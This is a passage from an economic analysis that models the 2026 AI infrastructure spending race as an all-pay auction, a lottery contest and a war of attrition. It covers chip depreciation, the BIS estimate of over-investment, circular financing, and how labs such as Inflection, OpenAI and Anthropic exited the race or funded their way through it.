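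Spending that rises at all the companies at once is weak evidence for any of these descriptions, because they would also all build more if each were responding to the same growth in demand. A company that increased its spending because a rival had done so, while its own orders stayed flat, would be better evidence. The public statements of October 2026 contain no such case, though a company would have little reason to disclose one.

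### How much of the spending is sunk

If a company that loses the race can recover a fraction d of its spending through resale or reuse, only the remaining 1 − d counts as a bid. The value of d depends heavily on what the company bought. S&P Global reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 spending is for servers and the rest is for data centres and networking equipment. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's spending goes on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

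A company that uses its new chips only to train models, earns no other income from them, and drops out after two years would lose $48 of every $100 it spent. This assumes that it divides its spending as Alphabet does, with $60 going to servers and $40 to buildings and other long-lived assets. It also assumes that chips lose value evenly over a three-year working life and that the other assets keep 80% of their value. The company would then lose two-thirds of its server spending, or $40, and a fifth of the rest, or $8.

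| Working life of the chips | Bid per $100 spent, Alphabet's mix | Bid per $100 spent, Microsoft's mix |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 28 | 30 |
| 3 years | 48 | 55 |
| 2 years | 68 | 80 |

Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion, which amounts to a bid of $56 billion if its chips last six years and $136 billion if they last two.

When d is higher, equal rivals in an all-pay auction spend more, and the amount they fail to recover still adds up to V. With a prize of 100 and the 52% recovery in Alphabet's three-year case, two rivals would spend about 208 in total. Pichai's point that Alphabet can reuse its data centres is therefore a reason to expect more building.

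#### How long the chips last

Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. One reason is that chips wear out when they run hard for most of the day, and an unnamed Google engineer put their life at one to two years, or three at most. The other reason is that new chips make old ones uncompetitive. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as its H100, the previous generation. Kshirsagar invites corrections, and the claim about wear depends heavily on one anonymous estimate.

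The companies disagree about how long their equipment lasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. These choices affect the year in which a cost appears in the accounts but not the size of the bid, which depends on what the chips can later earn or be resold for.

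The argument about obsolescence is also weaker while capacity is short. An old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour when new and costs 30 cents an hour to run. If newer chips push the rent down to 50 cents, the chip is still worth running, but its hourly margin has fallen from $1.70 to 20 cents. A buyer would then pay at most about an eighth of what the chip was worth when new. A chip can therefore stay in use for the six years assumed in the accounts and still lose most of its resale value in three.

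Resale value would also fall furthest when companies most needed it. A single company that gave up in 2026 could easily find tenants for its data centres, but if demand for AI disappointed everyone, they would all be trying to rent out spare capacity at once. Kshirsagar draws a related comparison with the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. Buyers of bankrupt networks got fibre they could use for decades, whereas three-year-old chips would be of little help to a new company competing with owners of the latest ones.

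#### Leases and other uses

Leasing can reduce a company's bid, but only if the lease is short or the company can cancel it. A tenant with a firm fifteen-year lease owes the rent even if it loses the race, just as an owner has already paid for the building. Alphabet's $130.5 billion of leases that have not started should be counted among its commitments, though they are not yet in its capital spending. Alphabet pays on the $98.5 billion of guarantees only if the other companies fail to pay.

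Cloud companies can reuse spare capacity most easily. If Google needed fewer chips for its own models, it could rent the spare ones to cloud customers, and it already sells complete systems of its own AI chips. Such capacity currently has a market. S&P Global reports that in the summer of 2026 Alphabet was short of capacity and was renting it from other cloud providers for more than its own capacity costs.

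Meta has no comparable cloud business, so more of its spending is at risk. However, Zuckerberg told investors in July that Meta was "potentially selling compute directly", according to Constellation Research's *Meta feels the AI squeeze in Q2*. Morningstar's *Meta earnings* predicts that Meta will pursue such sales in 2027, and describes its data centres as an asset with several uses while computing power is scarce. Until Meta has signed up customers, its d is a forecast.

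### Whether the prize goes by rank

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all increased their cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, whereas the second-highest bidder in an all-pay auction gets nothing. Revenue at Amazon Web Services rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Google Cloud grew 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion.

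These growth rates imply that AWS, the largest of the three, fell from about 47% of their combined cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to about 42% a year later. The comparison is rough because each company defines its cloud business differently, but in a winner-take-all market, the leader's share should be rising.

Customers have also signed contracts for years of future service. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to its *FY27 Q1* results, while Amazon's order backlog is $578 billion and Alphabet's is $567.7 billion. Signed orders make building less risky, but the revenue depends on customers being able to pay, and some of the largest are AI laboratories that must keep raising money to do so. Amazon's new agreements in the quarter included one with OpenAI.

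While every cloud company is short of capacity, a new data centre at one of them takes few customers from the others, so building it is ordinary investment. If supply caught up with demand, the companies would compete for a fixed amount of business, and each one's share might roughly follow its share of capacity. The lottery contest also describes this situation, because a company that has a third of all capacity and receives a third of a prize of 100 gets the same average return as one that has a one-in-three chance of the whole prize. Three equal companies would then spend a total of 67, and each would keep a net gain of 11.

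Competition among AI models could still be more lopsided than competition among cloud providers, but Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, and most businesses to use several. This suits Amazon, whose Bedrock service already sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and two Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so it can profit from AI without knowing which laboratory will win.

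An executive who expects the first very capable AI to design its own successors would put a far higher value on coming first. That belief cannot be tested against cloud revenue in 2026, because the advantage has yet to appear, but it may still drive spending today. Zuckerberg's remark about the danger of moving too slowly makes most sense if he holds this kind of view.

### Capacity for customers and capacity for training

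Companies broadly use computing capacity either to serve customers, by running finished models or renting out machines, or to train new models and run research experiments. Serving customers brings in revenue as the capacity is used, while training and research pay off only if the resulting models attract enough business. A training run that produces the third-best model costs as much as one that produces the best, and the company cannot resell the computing time it used.

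The hyperscalers publish no figures for how they divide their computing capacity among uses. Zuckerberg said on Meta's July call that a substantial share trains leading models and the rest goes to the core business, new products and outside customers, according to an automated summary by VectorShift. The best numerical estimate is for OpenAI, a laboratory rather than a hyperscaler. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to serving users.

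OpenAI's split is a poor guide to a cloud company, which also hosts websites and databases for other businesses. It is probably also out of date, because use of AI models has grown quickly. The volume of text that models process on Amazon's Bedrock service rose nearly seventeenfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The two uses also compete for the same machines. Some of the shortage that cloud companies report may therefore come from their own laboratories, so it does not prove that all the new capacity is for customers. In July 2026, for example, Google had just begun its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Alphabet was also renting outside capacity at the time.

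The part of capital spending that most resembles a bid is what a company uses for its own training and research and could not recover if its models fell behind. If t is the share of capital spending used for training and research, and d is the fraction of that share the company could recover, the bid is t × (1 − d) of the total. Suppose Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, uses 40% of it for training and research, and could recover half of that. Its bid would be $28 billion, a fifth of its capital spending. If it used 60% for training and research and could recover only 30% of that, its bid would be about $59 billion. These percentages are guesses, but they show how far a bid can fall below total capital spending even when training and research take most of the capacity.

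By this measure, the companies that supply their own frontier laboratories make the largest bids. Klein puts Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX in this group, and says that Amazon and Oracle have chosen to concentrate on selling capacity to others. For the next year or two the bidding resembles an all-pay auction, because companies have already ordered much of what they will install. After that they have more choice about whether to keep bidding, as in a war of attrition. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in July that the company wanted as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027 but was keeping its plans flexible from 2028.

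Some of the spending on Amazon's data centres also counts as bids in an all-pay auction, but Amazon's customers make most of those bids. A laboratory that signs a long contract for capacity to train its models must pay whether or not the models succeed. Amazon bears the loss only if the laboratory runs out of money and no other customer will pay as much for the capacity.

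## The Bank for International Settlements' estimate of over-investment

The industry can be building too much even if each company's bid is a small part of its capital spending. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), published in July 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The estimate rises to about three times the efficient level if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices increase sales by less.

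If the ratios applied to everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026, a third of it (about $240 billion) would be excess at the lower ratio and two-thirds at the higher. The estimate is Rungcharoenkitkul's, not an official BIS position, although the BIS used the same model in its annual report.

### A contest for a few dominant positions

The contestants are companies building AI capacity in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Rungcharoenkitkul assumes that a few of them will become dominant, so the model has several prizes rather than the one prize of a standard all-pay auction.

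Rungcharoenkitkul cites a 1996 paper by Clark and Riis that extends the lottery contest to several winners. Spending buys tickets as before. After the first draw the winner drops out, and the remaining contestants' tickets go into a second draw, and so on until every position has an owner. With n equal contestants and k positions worth v each, total spending is

v × (n − k) × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

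With a single position, this reduces to the lottery formula V(n − 1)/n. The table divides a total prize of 100 equally among the positions.

| Dominant positions | Value of each | Total spending by five equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 68 |
| 3 | 33 | 52 |
| 4 | 25 | 32 |

Spending falls as the number of positions rises, because each position is worth less and a company that misses the first can still win another. Spending therefore depends heavily on what executives believe about the future market. If Andy Jassy of Amazon is right that six to eight comparable frontier models will coexist, companies have much less reason to outspend each other than if only two survive.

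### Why each company builds too much

The prize in that table is fixed, so all the spending is waste, but real data centres also produce something. Investment is at its efficient level when the last dollar adds one dollar of value to society. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that companies invest past this point because part of what each one gains is taken from its rivals.

An example much cruder than Rungcharoenkitkul's model shows how this happens. Suppose two companies collect all of a market's value and divide it in proportion to what each has invested. The total value is 20 times the square root of their combined investment, with both measured in billions of dollars. If they invest $100 billion between them, the market is worth $200 billion, and another billion of investment would add a billion of value, so $100 billion is the efficient amount.

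But the company that invests the extra billion gains about $1.5 billion, because its share of the market grows too. Its rival loses about $0.5 billion. Both companies therefore keep investing until their combined total reaches $225 billion. At that point an extra billion earns the investor exactly $1 billion: $0.67 billion in new value and $0.33 billion taken from the rival.

The companies have now invested 225, which is 2.25 times the efficient amount. The market is worth 300 at that level, so they keep 75 between them, compared with 100 if they had stopped at the efficient amount. They would have to invest 400, four times the efficient amount, to use up everything the market pays them. Over-investment of 1.5 times, or even three times, therefore does not mean that the companies have spent the whole prize.

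### Why the estimate runs from 1.5 to three

New capacity lowers prices. When demand is elastic, the lower prices attract many new uses, so most of what a company earns from a new data centre is an addition to the market. They attract few new uses when demand is inelastic, and the company then has to fill the data centre mainly by taking customers from competitors.

To illustrate, suppose the market's value in the example grows with investment raised to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5 (the square root), and is scaled so that the efficient level is still 100. At that level, an extra billion brings the investor about $2.2 billion, of which about $1.2 billion comes from its rival. The two companies stop investing at about 302, or three times the efficient amount. The match with Rungcharoenkitkul's upper figure is a coincidence, but the direction of the effect is the same.

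The example also assumes that companies collect all the value they create. If customers received 50 cents of benefit beyond each dollar they paid, the efficient investment would be 225, which is what the two rivals build. If they received an extra dollar of benefit, it would be 400, and the rivals would build too little. In ordinary markets, where everyone pays the same price and many buyers would have paid more, competition between a few companies usually produces too little capacity. For over-investment to occur, a large part of the spending has to improve companies' positions against their rivals without adding much service, as when several laboratories train models that do nearly the same job.

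Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. These sources record what companies spend and what customers pay, but not how much more the service is worth to customers. *The AI investment race* describes the 1.5 figure in its summary as a conservative baseline. But the estimate would be too high if users gain far more from AI than they pay for it.

### Committing early, and with borrowed money

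The model also covers when companies invest and how they pay for it. A company that builds early gets a head start, so each has a reason to commit before it knows how useful AI will be.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth either 140 or 40, with equal probability. Building it now loses 10 on average. A company that waits until the value is known will build only in the good case, for an average gain of 20. But suppose a head start earns a company 35 and costs its rival 35. If the rival waits, building now yields 25 on average, while waiting yields 20. If the rival builds now, building now yields −10, while waiting yields −15. Both companies therefore build at once and expect to lose 10 each, though each would expect to gain 20 if both waited.

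Half the time, both are then left with data centres worth 40. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the rush to commit makes a bust more likely and that only a strong productivity outcome can sustain the boom. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* adds that shortages of electricity and chips may make this worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity.

Debt makes weak demand more damaging. Imagine three companies that each own chips worth 100 and owe 30, 50 and 70. Weak demand cuts the value of each company's chips to 60. The company that owes 70 is now insolvent, and its lenders sell its chips. With few buyers for such specialised hardware, the sale pushes the price down to 45. That makes the company owing 50 insolvent too. If all three had owed 30, nobody would have had to sell and the price would have stayed at 60.

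Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected in January that AI companies would have to fund more of their investment with debt and less from their own cash flow, but judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By October, long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of AI investment, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026).

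Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that forced sales might do little for new competitors because chips age so quickly. Companies that survived a bust could then keep their dominant positions, which would make surviving more valuable and give companies another reason to stay in the race.

### Circular financing

Some of the money in the race comes from circular financing, in which a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI laboratory and the laboratory commits to buying chips or computing capacity from its investor.

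Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that promises to spend $10 billion on the company's data centres. The laboratory can make a larger bid than its own revenue would support. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, but the money was originally its own. If the laboratory fails, the cloud company loses its stake and its customer, and is left with the data centre it built. A backlog of signed orders is weaker evidence of outside demand when the seller has helped to finance the buyer.

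Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, measured how common these ties are. They classified 1,246 companies as AI firms and found 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. Deals that other AI firms took part in made up 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms. Of the deals between AI firms, 16.1% were between companies that also traded with each other, and these accounted for 46.4% of the total value of such deals. In 64% of circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

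The 46.4% figure overstates how much suppliers and customers themselves invested. Frost and colleagues count the full value of a funding round if any of its AI investors trades with the company raising the money. They also count trade at any time in the five years, whether or not it was part of the deal.

A supplier can have sound reasons to finance its customer. A cloud company can see how heavily a laboratory uses its machines and how fast that use is growing, which a bank cannot. Customers may also invest in suppliers to secure scarce inputs. Circular financing therefore does not prove that demand is inflated, but it connects companies that might otherwise fail separately. If a laboratory collapsed, its cloud provider could lose revenue and cut its chip orders, and the chip maker might then stop funding other laboratories. In Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis, one company's failure can spread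 this way, and more easily when the network is more concentrated.

### The annual report's scenarios

In its annual report, the BIS applied the model to total AI capital spending of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. It calculated the sector's net surplus, meaning revenue minus capital spending and debt payments, in two scenarios. In one, AI brings in all the expected revenue. In the other, productivity is half as high, some partnerships between hyperscalers and laboratories break up, and indebted companies have to sell assets.

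The surplus shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and it could become negative if AI falls short of expectations. With diminishing returns, the surplus should first rise with investment and then fall, so a decline implies that the companies are already investing more than would be best for them as a group.

This measure is closer to rent dissipation than to over-investment, because it counts only the companies' money. If the surplus were negative, the companies would have lost money as a group, but customers might have gained more than the companies lost. Over-investment is also possible when the surplus is positive, as in the example where two rivals invest 225 and keep 75.

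### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

The BIS compares the AI boom with four earlier ones. In each, a real technological advance attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and the reversal brought on a recession. According to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul also compares the AI boom with the canal, railway and dotcom booms. The BIS annual report measures each boom from its starting year.

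| Boom | What the BIS counts | Starting year |
|---|---|---|
| Canal mania | US spending on canal construction | 1835 |
| Railway mania | Investment in Great Britain | 1843 |
| Roaring twenties | US private fixed investment | 1921 |
| Dotcom boom | US private investment in information-processing equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI boom | Capital spending of AI hyperscalers | 2023 |

The growth rates are hard to compare because the 1920s figure covers a whole economy's private investment, while the AI figure covers a few companies chosen because they are spending heavily on AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a fivefold rise in the five hyperscalers' capital spending between 2023 and 2026. It projects a rise of only about 17% between 2022 and 2026 in all US private fixed investment, the measure used for the 1920s.

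Comparing spending as a share of GDP is fairer. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending at 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, whereas telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The AI boom is unusually large by this measure too, though some of the companies' spending is outside the United States.

History is less useful for predicting how the boom will end. The BIS chose four episodes that all ended badly, so they cannot show how often large investment booms end well.

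### An explanation without a contest

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, explain the same spending without assuming rivalry between companies. In their model, companies have discovered that AI is far more productive than they thought and are building the capacity that its productivity justifies.

An AI sector with capital K and productivity z produces

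Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α,

where α is capital's share of output. One more unit of capital adds α × (z/K)^(1 − α) to output. Companies invest until this equals the return that investors require plus depreciation. If productivity suddenly rises to 2.7 times its old level, the two sides balance again only when the capital stock has also grown to 2.7 times its old size. With α at one third, each unit of capital would initially produce almost twice as much as before, so companies would hurry to build even if they had no competitors.

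Wachter and Wachter instead start from the spending and infer the productivity that would justify it. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $1,090 billion in 2027, which is their own estimate because no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even, they find that productivity must have risen by a factor of about 2.7. For 2026, they expected $690 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which now plan to spend about $730 billion.

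A single jump of this size would add about 5 percentage points to US growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years, and in their most favourable scenario AI adds 58 points. Even the lowest figure is about ten times what economists estimate from the time AI saves on individual tasks. Either the companies see something those economists have missed, or they are also building for another reason.

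A contest would be such a reason, and the break-even assumption would hide it. When the two rivals in the earlier example have invested 225, an investor that spends an extra billion breaks even, but a third of the billion it gets back comes from its rival. Anyone who assumed there was no rivalry would overestimate how productive AI is.

The possible error is large. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the efficient capital stock grows in proportion to productivity. A productivity jump of 1.8 times would be enough to explain the capital stock if it were 1.5 times the efficient level, and no jump would be needed if it were three times that level. This calculation mixes two models and is only a rough guide, but it shows that each estimate depends on assumptions about the other explanation.

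Both explanations can be partly right. A more productive technology justifies more investment and also makes a dominant position more valuable, so the efficient level of investment and the excess above it can grow together.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

Revenue alone will not show whether a contest drove the spending. Poor returns could result from a contest, but also from optimism about a technology that then disappointed. A contest could also produce high returns if AI proves valuable enough to pay for the excess investment.

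Share prices could be more informative. If companies are mainly taking business from each other, an unexpected increase in one company's spending should lower its rivals' share prices. If the increase mainly reflects better prospects for AI, the rivals' share prices should rise. A single announcement can have both effects, so researchers would need to study many announcements and separate increases backed by new customer orders from those made to catch up with a competitor.

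Customers' response to lower prices would also help show where in Rungcharoenkitkul's range the excess lies. If usage grows so fast that revenue rises even as prices fall, new capacity is mostly enlarging the market, and the excess is probably nearer the lower end. Flat or falling revenue would suggest the upper end.

Another possible test is what happens to total investment when a company drops out. If expected demand justifies all the current building, the remaining companies should build the capacity that the departing one would have built. In a contest, total investment should fall, but the fall may be hard to see. In the square-root market used earlier, total investment would fall from 324 with five equal companies to 306 with four, a drop of less than 6%. The four largest spenders plan to increase their combined capital spending by more than 70% in 2026, which would easily hide a change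 of that size.

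## Which AI laboratories left, merged or found the money to stay

Three well-funded start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, gave up building frontier models in 2024. xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in the competition by raising tens of billions of dollars at a time. The war of attrition is a suitable model for these decisions, but its predictions about who leaves are limited. With two equal rivals, it gives each an even chance of leaving first, and with unequal rivals, its simplest version wrongly predicts which will leave first.

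### Why the stronger company seems to leave first

Suppose winning is worth 100 to company A and 50 to company B, and each pays 10 a year to stay in. In the mixed equilibrium, each company quits at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and staying. B pays 10 a year for a chance at 50, so A quits at a rate of 20% per year. A pays 10 a year for a chance at 100, so B quits at a rate of 10% per year. In general, each company's exit rate is its opponent's annual cost divided by its opponent's prize.

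So A, which has more to gain, quits at twice B's rate and wins only one contest in three. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, works through a similar example, calls the result strange and suggests that, more realistically, the company with less to gain might leave at once. B leaving at once is also an equilibrium, like Maynard Smith's conventions, but so is A leaving at once, and this version of the model gives no reason to favour either.

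A little doubt about each side's resolve settles the matter. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of being stubborn, meaning it never quits. An ordinary A quits at a rate of 20% per year, so the longer A stays, the more B suspects that A is stubborn. After about 23 years, only a stubborn A would remain. An ordinary B quits at half that rate, so B would have to stay about 46 years to convince A that it is stubborn.

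Those two dates have to coincide, because an ordinary company has no reason to stay once it is sure its rival will never leave. They can coincide only if B often leaves at the start. In this example, the chance of that is 1 − √z by Levin's formula, where z is the chance that a company never quits. With z at 1%, B leaves immediately 90% of the time, and A's chance of winning rises from 33% to about 93%. Even with z at 0.01%, B leaves immediately 99% of the time.

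Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, instead assume that each company knows its own costs but not its rival's. Companies with high costs leave early, so the longer a rival stays, the lower its costs probably are, and each company grows more pessimistic. They also allow some chance that a company's costs are low enough for it to stay for ever even if its rival does too, which gives the game a single equilibrium.

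Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, had volunteers play 3,800 contests of this type. The less efficient side usually left, as in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiment, and exit times were surprisingly close to the model's predictions.

### More contestants than places

AI has had more than two contestants, and it may have room for more than one winner. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) models N + K companies competing for N places. If a company stops paying when it leaves, the K − 1 companies with the least to gain drop out immediately, even though no company knows what a place is worth to the others. This leaves N + 1 companies. With ten laboratories and three places, six would leave at once and the other four would keep spending until one more gave up.

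A company about to leave cannot win by waiting a moment longer if at least two others must also leave before the contest ends. Waiting only adds to its costs, so it leaves immediately. A company has a reason to hold out only when a single exit would end the contest.

The result changes if leavers keep paying until the contest ends. Companies that back rival technical standards can face this, because they all lose sales until the industry settles on one. If a leaver still pays its full costs, leaving early saves nothing, and each company's exit time does not depend on how many others remain. Levin also covers leavers who pay only part of their former costs. If they pay half, companies wait half as long when two must leave as when one must, and a quarter as long when three must.

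### When investors can stop the money

A laboratory may also leave because it runs out of cash. Suppose everyone knows that one laboratory's money will last two years and that nobody will lend it more. A rival that pays 10 a year to compete for a prize of 100 will wait that long. The first laboratory is then certain to lose, and Levin points out that such a contestant does better to quit at the start than to compete until its money runs out.

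A large funding round can discourage rivals as well as pay bills, because billions of dollars in the bank are harder to fake than a promise to keep spending. In Maynard Smith's model of the war of attrition, animals gain nothing by announcing how long they will fight, because any of them could bluff.

However, investors often cannot tell whether managers are spending money well, so they release it in stages rather than all in advance, and threaten to stop if results are poor. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, show that this threat encourages rivals to damage the firm's results.

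Suppose a rich company would gain 100 if a start-up left the market. By cutting its prices, at a cost of 5, it can make the start-up miss a revenue target. If that raises the chance of the investors pulling out by 10 percentage points, the price cut has an expected gain of 10, which is more than it costs. If the investors had promised two more years of money regardless, the chance might rise by only 2 points, and the price cut would lose money. But the same promise would protect managers who wasted the money. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract balances the risk of such price cuts against the risk of waste.

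Alphabet and Meta have the deep pockets this argument requires, since advertising pays for their AI work. In the summer of 2026, Meta was selling its Muse Spark model for less than comparable Chinese models. That fits the theory, but a latecomer trying to win customers would also charge little, even if it had no hope of driving rivals out of the market.

### Three exits in 2024

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all left in the same way. A much larger company hired the founders and many of the staff and paid to license the technology, while the start-up continued in reduced form. These deals matter for merger policy because they avoided an ordinary takeover. The companies did not publish full terms, so the payments in the table are press estimates.

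| Laboratory | Date of deal | Hiring company | Money raised beforehand, $ billion | Reported payment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Inflection had the most money of the three. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with two partners and raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 alone. Nine months later he moved to Microsoft with most of his staff. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had admirers but little revenue, and each new generation of models would cost more than the last.

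Adept was building software that could operate other programs for office workers. When it left, it said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its own models. Character.AI stopped training its own large models but kept its very popular site, where people talk to invented characters. Google got back Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known researchers, who had left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI.

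Investors seem to have done well. Character.AI's investors reportedly received about two and a half times the price new investors had paid in 2023. Investors in Inflection and Adept reportedly recovered at least roughly what they had put in. The payments to those two companies were smaller than the sums they had raised, so the reports can be right only if unspent money made up the difference or the estimates counted shares the investors kept.

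### xAI and Apple

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2025 it was reportedly using up about $1 billion a month. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI with shares, valuing it at $250 billion. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June by listing on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

BSB and Sky stopped competing with each other when they merged. SpaceX's purchase of xAI gave the laboratory a richer parent company but left the number of contestants unchanged, because SpaceX had no AI laboratory of its own.

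SpaceX also raised money to stay in an unusual way, by renting computing capacity to two competitors. It had capacity to spare because xAI's Grok models had fallen behind. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month and Alphabet $920 million a month, or about $26 billion a year in total. SpaceX also bought Cursor, a maker of coding software, and used its data to train Grok 4.5. By the summer of 2026, that model had made the company competitive again, though not the leader.

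Apple never made a large bid. In January 2026 it announced a multi-year agreement to base its own AI models on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Alphabet's capital spending plan for 2026 is about 200 times as large. If Apple can rent a frontier model this cheaply, it loses little by not having the best one, so winning the race is worth little to it. The auction model would then predict that Apple stays out.

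### How OpenAI and Anthropic pay to stay

OpenAI and Anthropic have both needed outside money, since neither has a large advertising company or a rocket company behind it. By late 2026, however, their positions were very different.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion | almost $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | about $21 billion | more than $8 billion |
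| Recent revenue | about $50 billion a year (end of November 2026) | $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Recent operating loss | $13.5 billion in one quarter | $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Latest fundraising | seeking up to $20 billion at a value of $1.25 trillion | raised $81.3 billion at a value of $1.5 trillion |
| Stock market listing | planned for the first half of 2027 | 19 November 2026 |

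#### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion that year, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

OpenAI's growth then stalled, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, attributes this largely to the disappointing reception of its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by combining income from current subscriptions with a projection based on recent usage, so the $50 billion is a sales rate, not money received.

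OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has struggled to complete its $20 billion funding round, which would cover just over five months at that rate. Both the amount and the valuation are lower than OpenAI sought in September, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

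OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded in early December by telling staff to judge projects by the revenue they would bring in and to plan six months ahead rather than two years. In a war of attrition, revenue reduces the net cost of staying. But a six-month horizon may lead a laboratory to neglect research that would help it win later, although Brockman said OpenAI would keep investing in its best reasoning models and some other long-term projects.

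Results disappointed and investors became reluctant, which matches the first half of Bolton and Scharfstein's mechanism. In the second half, a rival sets out to cause the disappointment, and there is no sign of that here. Anthropic and Google took business from OpenAI, but they would have wanted those customers even if OpenAI had not depended on investors.

#### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it was much smaller than OpenAI until 2026. In May of that year it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering to date.

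Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, explains that nearly all of this loss came from accounting changes, mainly because Anthropic's rising value increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares). Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

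In Fudenberg and Tirole's terms, a company whose operations produce cash is close to the type that never has to leave. But part of Anthropic's cash came from the timing of payments to suppliers and from customers. Its bills are also about to grow. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half, and a single equipment lease will cost it about $125 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year.

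That lease is one of many. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of computing commitments, most of which the company cannot cancel. That is more than eleven years of Anthropic's revenue at the second quarter's rate.

OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so no equally detailed figure exists for its commitments. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI was reportedly telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The shorter period explains only part of the difference, which suggests many of the earlier commitments were plans OpenAI could still change.

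### When a long contract keeps a laboratory in the race

A contract that a laboratory cannot cancel makes quitting less attractive, because the laboratory must still pay after it quits. Suppose a laboratory pays 10 a year to compete, and 6 of that is for computing capacity under such a contract. If nobody else wants the capacity, leaving saves only 4 a year, which is the figure to use in the exit formulas.

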